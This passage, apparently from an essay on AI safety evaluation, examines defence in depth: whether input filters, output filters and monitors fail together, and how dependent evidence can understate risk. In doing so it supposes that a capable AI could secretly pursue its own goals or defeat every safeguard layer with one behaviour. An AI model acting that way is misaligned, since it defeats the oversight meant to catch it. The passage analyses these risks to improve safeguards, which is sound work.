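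This reply works best for opponents whose behaviour testers can sample. Littlewood and Strigini concede that extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The same would presumably apply to an AI system much more capable than its testers. In such cases, probabilities would express the testers' judgement, and a joint miss rate from known cases would show only how well the stack stops those cases.

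### Official statements on layered safeguards

Governments and AI companies widely endorse layered defences, but they rarely say how often the layers fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that nobody who recommends layers states how much protection a layer adds.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that several layers can compensate for flaws in individual ones. The 2026 edition is more cautious. The key points of its chapter on technical safeguards say that defence in depth "may be needed" because each safeguard has limitations, and give the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. They don't mention whether these safeguards fail independently, but they name the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge, and add that developers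 vary widely in how much they disclose.

Dung and Mai cite Google DeepMind, which appeals to defence in depth against misuse, and OpenAI, which lists it as a core principle. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. It was published after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Strengthening each safeguard should make it fail less often, but the three add less to one another if the same behaviour can defeat them all.

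Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute treat dependence more explicitly, although they write about evidence for safety rather than detectors. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, the real risk is much higher, even if every paper reports its own results correctly. They warn that findings can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated, and that the dependence can change suddenly when a new system gains an ability that all the earlier work had ruled out. One possible remedy they mention is Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how each piece of evidence depends on the others and attach probabilities to those links.

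An operator also needs a target before choosing a sample size. In a comparison with aviation and nuclear power, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Without such a limit, nobody can say what joint miss rate would be too high, or whether a stack needs 300 test cases or 3,000.
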